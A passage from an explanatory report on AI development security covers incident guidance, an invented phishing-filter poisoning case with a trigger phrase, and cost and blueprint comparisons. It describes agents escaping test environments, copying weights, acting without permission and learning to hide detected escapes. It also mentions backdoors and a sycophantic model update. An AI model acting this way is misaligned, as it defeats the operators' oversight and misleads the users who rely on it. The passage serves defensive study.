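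A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash. The code's security measures are mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights. This is worthwhile, but keeping weights secret does not prevent them from being trained on false gradients.

### The October 2026 incident practices

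NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies want to prevent and contain "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the operator's restrictions. For example, an agent might contact outsiders or make a payment without permission.

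Before training, organisations should limit each agent's access, restrict its network traffic to an approved list where possible, and find any way it could copy model weights. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. In most of the guidance discussed so far, by contrast, the attacker is a person and the model is the target.

The practices help most with model versions. According to a summary in the National Law Review, organisations should keep the weights, intermediate checkpoints and logs needed to investigate an incident. Before restarting, they should rebuild from verified copies of the weights, code and tool settings. They should also check that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

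Recovery during training needs care because the model is still learning. Suppose an agent improves its score by escaping its test environment. If the developer resumes training with that score included, the next updates will make another escape more likely. If the developer penalises only the escapes it detects, the agent may learn to hide them. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

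The practices deal much less with how a model acquired its behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor from their main definition of a control incident, because they count those actions as instructed by an adversary. If a trigger caused one of the agents trained by Hu and colleagues to run an attacker's command, that would not primarily be a control incident, though it could be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

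The distinction is logical but hard to apply during an emergency, because an operator sees the same forbidden command whether the agent chose it unprompted or learned it from a poisoned document. To classify the incident, investigators would need the data and lineage records that the ten practices largely leave to other guidance.

NIST plans to fill some of this gap. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and to cover incidents that involve training data, models and the AI supply chain. It is also considering guidance on logs of model changes and provenance, but there are no deadlines for any of this work.

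The workshop also identified a need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such records matter partly because an AI system may respond differently to similar inputs, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident.

### Does anyone follow these documents?

There seem to be no published figures on how many organisations follow the Cyber AI Profile, the overlays, the UK code, EN 304 223 or the October practices, and no audits comparing developers who follow them with developers who don't. It is too early to expect either for most of these documents, because NIST hasn't finished the profile or the overlays and the October practices are only weeks old. There can't be compliance figures for the AI Act's high-risk duties until those duties apply.

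The lack of evidence is more disappointing for the UK code, which is almost two years old, and for the NCSC principles, which are more than four years old. In 2022 the NCSC cited studies in which many machine-learning practitioners were unaware of the weaknesses of their methods or had no suitable tools for assessing them. It is not known whether the principles have changed this.

The EU's code of practice has a public list of signatories. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing commits a developer to follow the code, but it doesn't show that the developer's records are complete or that its tests were hard enough.

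Indirect evidence suggests that many developers skip voluntary measures. On Hugging Face, few developers signed their models with GPG, and most of the models that Jewitt and colleagues examined had no traceable training dataset. Large companies may do better, but these examples give little reason to think that publishing another recommendation will be enough.

### Should governments make the rules binding?

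Supporters of binding rules can point to this record. A developer who documents its data pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to customers who later need to trace a fault. If competitors skip the work, the careful developer is at a disadvantage. The overlays won't change this by themselves, since NIST lets organisations choose how many of its suggestions to adopt. The phishing company can't force the developer of a general model to disclose anything, but Article 53 gives the company at least some information without a negotiation.

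The main objection is that detailed rules could commit developers to methods that don't work. Suppose a government in early 2018 had required one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues were about to break. Developers might have had to keep paying for a useless defence until the government changed the law, and customers might have trusted the defence because it was compulsory.

Even the lists of attacks change quickly. NIST designed the overlays around the attacks in its 2025 catalogue. On 9 November 2026, before any overlay was complete, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition that focuses on AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA also expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out their practices. A legislature could hardly keep up with annual revisions.

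This objection is strong for robustness tests and backdoor scanners, which attackers can often defeat once they know the method. It is much weaker for record-keeping. Hashes, signatures and version control are mature, and a law requiring developers to identify the exact weights they released would probably not become outdated soon. Governments could therefore require such records now and leave test methods to guidance that experts can revise.

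Article 15 names attacks rather than defences, so it does not lock in a particular method. The drawback is that companies have considerable freedom to decide what is "appropriate", at least until harmonised standards or court decisions narrow the meaning.

Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force indirectly. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices are voluntary, but the lawyers who summarised them in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If the lawyers are right, a developer who ignored the practices could have to explain why after an incident, even though no law required them.

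## What would an adequate practice for securing machine-learning development contain?

An adequate practice makes attacks harder and, when one succeeds, lets the developer find and replace every affected model. In the invented case below, the company trains version 2.0 of its phishing filter. The details and prices are also invented, except where a source is named.

The company starts with an open-weight model, whose 7 billion weights anyone can download. It fine-tunes the model on 20 million documents, of which 12 million are e-mails licensed from two suppliers and 8 million are pages scraped from ten websites. It rents eight machines with eight GPUs each for 48 hours, or 64 × 48 = 3,072 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs $9,216.

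### From download to release

Before training, the company writes down what would stop the release. Nobody checks their own work.

| Stage | Control | Evidence it leaves | Who checks | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model intake | Pin one commit, accept only safetensors, verify the signature | Hash of every file, result of the signature check | Security engineer | A mismatch, or a file that can run code |
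| Data intake | Log each source, keep raw copies, read samples | Address, date, terms of use and hash of each document; reviewers' notes | A data engineer who didn't collect the data | A source nobody can identify, or labels nobody can explain |
| Training | Review code and settings, close the network, sign checkpoints | Code commit, data proportions, order of examples, log of restarts | An engineer who didn't start the run | An unexplained restart, or a checkpoint that doesn't match its signature |
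| Evaluation | Held-back e-mails, adaptive attacks, backdoor scan | Hash of the test set, all results, list of attacks nobody tried | A tester outside the training team | More than 5% of reworded scams missed, or a trigger found |
| Release | Sign all files, publish a bill of materials, start with a few customers | Signed manifest and version record | Product manager and security engineer | A missing record from any earlier stage |
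| Response | Keep the previous version ready and practise returning to it | Time the practice run took | Operations engineer | No earlier version that works |

When the company takes in data, it gives every source a trust level, with the lowest for websites where anyone can post, and it never overwrites the original data. OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide to securing each stage of machine-learning work, recommends both practices.

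Reviewers read 400 pages from each of the ten websites, which takes about 22 hours at 20 seconds a page. Suppose an attacker has planted 300 pages among the 40,000 from one website. The chance that the reviewers see at least one is

1 − (1 − 300/40,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If they instead drew the 4,000 documents at random from all 20 million, their chance of seeing a planted page would be only about 6%. They might also see a planted page without recognising it.

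The training settings need protection as well as the data. OpenSSF gives the example of an insider who changes the mix of two data sources from 50/50 to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable one. Every document still matches its hash, so checking the data does not reveal the change. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends recording these proportions cryptographically. The phishing company puts the proportions in a settings file that a second engineer reviews and signs.

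The coalition warns that an insider could alter a checkpoint and then force training to restart, so an unexplained restart stops the release even if the finished model performs well.

Because the company rents its machines, the cloud provider protects the buildings, servers and physical network, while the company is responsible for its operating systems, accounts and network rules. The coalition advises customers to ask for access logs, independent audits and signed proof that the machines match their stated configuration. A customer who rents 64 GPUs for two days will probably get little more than a standard audit report.

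In the evaluation, version 2.0 misses 2% of ordinary scams and 4% of reworded ones, so it passes. The scanner finds no backdoor. The company notes in the release record that nobody there has seen the general model's training data and that a hidden trigger remains possible.

### Three months after release

One of the ten websites is a forum where people post suspicious messages and vote on whether they are scams. Its operators announce that an intruder controlled a moderator's account for three weeks in the spring. In that time the intruder added 300 payment reminders, all marked harmless and with the same phrase in the footer.

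The reminders were harmless, so the votes were correct. The company's reviewers probably saw about three of them and had no reason to object. But the filter may have learned to treat the phrase as a sign that a message is safe.

The team works through its records:

1. The source log shows that the company scraped the forum during those three weeks, and the raw copies contain all 300 posts.
2. The processing records show that 240 of them survived deduplication and filtering.
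3. The training log shows when the model read each one.
4. The version records show which other models came from version 2.0.

| Version | How the company made it | Did it train on the forum? | Share of scams with the phrase it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Fine-tuned before the company scraped the forum | No | 4% |
| 2.0 | The run described above | Yes | 41% |
| 2.0 quantised | Converted from 2.0 | Through 2.0 | 40% |
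| 2.1 | Fine-tuned from 2.0 on new, clean e-mails | Through 2.0 | 33% |
| Mini | Trained from different starting weights on scores that 2.0 gave to other e-mails | Through 2.0's scores | 3% |

The figures in the last column come from a new test, in which the team adds the phrase to 1,000 known scams. The team couldn't have run this test before the announcement revealed the phrase.

The version records matter most for 2.1 and Mini. A search of their own training data would find no forum posts, and an ancestry test on the weights would probably not connect Mini to 2.0. This phrase does not affect Mini, but the team needed the record to know that it should test Mini.

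A spreadsheet is enough to track five versions. For organisations with many models, OpenSSF suggests GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), a tool that combines such records into one searchable graph. If a data source turns out to be malicious, an organisation can search the graph to find which models need retraining.

### Rollback or retraining?

The team can return to version 1.4 the same day, but 1.4 misses 4% of ordinary scams and 2.0 misses only 2%. The better choice depends on how many scammers use the phrase. If q is the share of scams that contain it, 2.0 misses

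0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.41 × q

of all scams. This equals 1.4's 4% when q is about 0.05. If more than one scam in twenty contains the phrase, customers are safer with the old version. The announcement is public, so scammers could pass that level quickly.

The company could instead keep 2.0 and add a rule that blocks the phrase. That would be the better choice if the team knew the intruder had planted only one trigger. But its only evidence is the forum operators' list, and the operators may have missed some posts. The team adds the rule within an hour and also returns customers of 2.0 and 2.1 to version 1.4. It leaves Mini in service for now.

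Rollbacks need their own safeguards because an attacker might want to bring back a model version with a known weakness. OpenSSF advises developers to prevent updates that install an old and possibly vulnerable model, so the company's servers refuse older versions unless two named people sign an exception. The team practised this before release.

Rolling back gives the team time to make a clean version. The team can't make one by resuming from an earlier checkpoint, because the training program shuffled the data, spreading the planted posts throughout the dataset. The model read the whole dataset three times in 48 hours, so when the program saved the first checkpoint after two hours, the model had already read an eighth of the dataset, including about 240 ÷ 8 = 30 of the planted posts.

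Unlearning would save at most $9,216 in computing and leave doubt about whether it had worked. The team therefore retrains from the downloaded model and leaves out everything posted on the forum during the three weeks, including posts that look harmless. Training takes two days and the full set of tests takes another two weeks. The team then makes new versions of 2.1, Mini and the quantised model.

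The choice would be harder for the developer of a leading model. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At those prices, a developer would probably try filters around the model or further training on clean data before retraining from scratch, even though neither filters nor further training reliably removes a backdoor.

### What do the controls cost?

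No published figures seem to exist for the total cost of such a practice, or for how much each control reduces the risk. The estimates below combine published overheads with assumed prices of $3 per GPU-hour, $800 per working day and $25 per terabyte of storage per month, and the numbers of working days are also assumed. The order of the controls reflects a judgement of how much risk each one removes for its cost.

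| Order | Control | Estimated cost | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pin and hash downloads, refuse files that can run code | $400 | Half a day |
| 2 | Keep the previous version ready, with a full version record | $800 | One day; 14 gigabytes of storage costs almost nothing |
| 3 | Close the network, separate accounts, require a second approval | $1,600 | Two days |
| 4 | Log every source and keep the raw pages for a year | $2,640 | Three days, plus $240 to store 0.8 terabytes |
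| 5 | Read samples from the ten websites | $2,200 | 22 hours |
| 6 | Run adaptive attacks and a backdoor scan | $12,000 | 15 days |
| 7 | Keep all 24 checkpoints for a year | $600 | About 2 terabytes |
| 8 | Attest the training pipeline | $8,700 | Ten days, plus 8% of the GPU bill, the upper limit in Atlas's tests |
| 9 | Add a ninth machine to repeat the others' work | $1,150 | One-eighth more GPU time |

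The first six cost about $19,600, roughly twice as much as the training run. Almost all of that is staff time. Storage is cheap, even for checkpoints of about 84 gigabytes each. They are that large because a common training method stores a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages for it, and each of these three values takes four bytes.

Adaptive testing ranks sixth only because it takes so much work, and a company that sells a security product should still pay for it. Checkpoints rank low because they didn't help in the emergency, but an auditor would need them to repeat part of the run.

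The ninth machine comes last because faults are rare in a run this small. Meta's Llama 3 training averaged one identified fault per 144,000 GPU-days. This run takes 64 × 2 = 128 GPU-days, so at that rate the chance of a fault is about 1 in 1,100. If a fault meant repeating the whole run, the expected loss would be about $8, too little to justify spending $1,150 on the extra machine. The machine would pay for itself only if the fault rate, including unnoticed faults, were about 140 times Meta's figure. This estimate excludes the harm that a faulty filter could do to customers.

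For a leading developer, the order would be quite different. Its run would have several such faults, so repeating some of the calculations would be near the top. A spare group of GPUs that adds 1% to the cost of a $78 million run would cost $780,000. Fifteen days of testing would cost almost nothing by comparison, but the developer would need far more testing than that.

### How do the published blueprints compare?

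OpenSSF's guide comes closest to an adequate practice. It divides machine-learning work into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and lists the threats, controls, free tools and responsible people for each. It assigns a security specialist to every stage, alongside the engineers who do the work. A company with one security engineer could follow the guide only if that engineer had time to take part in every stage rather than only sign approvals.

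The OpenSSF guide would improve the case in two ways. It suggests running evaluations in a trusted execution environment, which would produce an attestation linking the model, the test set and the score, so nobody could invent a good result or train on the test e-mails. It also gives more attention to automatic retraining, where a system regularly learns from new data. If the company retrained its phishing filter every night, nobody could read samples by hand each time.

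The OpenSSF guide has little on distributed training. It mainly covers federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share model updates, and it doesn't cover faulty chips or false gradients inside one company's cluster. OpenSSF also acknowledges that many of the tools listed in the guide came from ordinary software security and don't properly handle weights, the provenance of training data or adversarial robustness.

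The Coalition for Secure AI covers rented infrastructure and the data record in more detail. Its record would include how many tokens came from each source and every change made to the raw data. In its work on signing, the Coalition for Secure AI also distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- an integrity claim, that a model has a particular hash
- a provenance claim, that a particular process made the model from particular inputs
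- a property claim, for example that the model reached a certain score on a test

A customer decides whose claims to trust and can stop trusting a supplier who signs a false one. This is practical because it doesn't require proof of every claim. But the customer first has to discover that a claim was false, and the phishing company could truthfully have signed all three claims for version 2.0.

RAND's levels instead measure how hard it would be to steal a model's weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against organised criminals or insiders, and level 5 as protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

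RAND deliberately leaves out model integrity, so a developer could reach level 5 and still release a filter with a backdoor. RAND also sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that anyone can download. That makes sense for secrecy, but the phishing company still has to protect its copy of the general model against changes.

The company's one reason to guard its own weights is that a scammer who stole the filter could test e-mails against it privately until one got through. RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, but the filter is 14 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick. So the company can't rely on noticing a large transfer and has to limit who can read the file.

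### Who should do what?

A small team should begin with the first five controls in the cost table, which take less than two working weeks in this case. It should also tell customers which data it used and which checks it skipped. It has little reason to build its own attestation system, but it should prefer suppliers and cloud providers that offer one.

A model hub can protect many users, including those who never check a signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that hubs verify signatures after upload and reject models that have invalid signatures or contain files not on the signed list. It concedes that this adds only a little protection for users who verify the model themselves, as they should. Sigstore suggests that hubs show the verification result on the model's page.

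Earlier failures suggest that a hub should never give a deleted account's name to someone else. It should also send security warnings to the programs that download a flawed model and to the owners of models derived from it.

Developers of leading models have the heaviest duties because everyone who builds on a model inherits its faults and can rarely inspect its training data. These developers should keep a searchable record of that data and search it when a customer reports a poisoned source. If the general model had also been trained on data from the forum, for example, only its developer could have told the phishing company. Developers should also sign each release, along with an account of how they made the model, repeat part of the calculations used to make it, and pay outsiders to run adaptive tests.

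These developers also have the most to lose from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research methods, which are harder to guard because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. All three come from work on secrecy, so a developer who follows them still needs separate controls for data and training.

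### Is this just paperwork?

Past failures are a fair way to test this objection. The table shows which controls would probably have stopped or limited each one.

| Failure | What would probably have helped | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code | Refusing files that can run code | A valid signature from the attacker |
| Poisoned release of LiteLLM | Staying with a pinned, hashed version | Records of training data |
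| Ray servers open to the internet | A closed network and a log-in | Dataset and version records |
| Sabotage by a ByteDance intern | Separate permissions and a second approval | A closed network |
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | A test for sycophancy that could block the release | Hashes and signatures |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Comparison with databases of known abuse images | Reading random samples |
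| Faulty chips in Meta's Llama 3 run | Repeating calculations | Signed checkpoints |
| Leak of a leading model's weights, of which RAND counts at least one case | Limits on who can copy the weights | Signatures |

The objection is partly right, because written records of data and versions would not have prevented any of these failures. Most of the useful controls block something, such as a file, a connection or a release. A company that filled in every document but left its cluster open to the internet would be less secure than one that kept no documents but closed off its cluster.

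Records are useful after an incident. In the hypothetical emergency, without its records the company would not have known whether it had scraped the forum in the three bad weeks, and version 2.1 would probably have stayed in service. However, no well-documented case exists of an outsider poisoning a commercial model through web text, so this benefit is less certain than that of a closed network.

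A company can test with little effort whether its records are usable. Once or twice a year, someone picks a data source at random and asks the team to list every model that depends on it. If the team can't do this within a day, the records need fixing before a real emergency.
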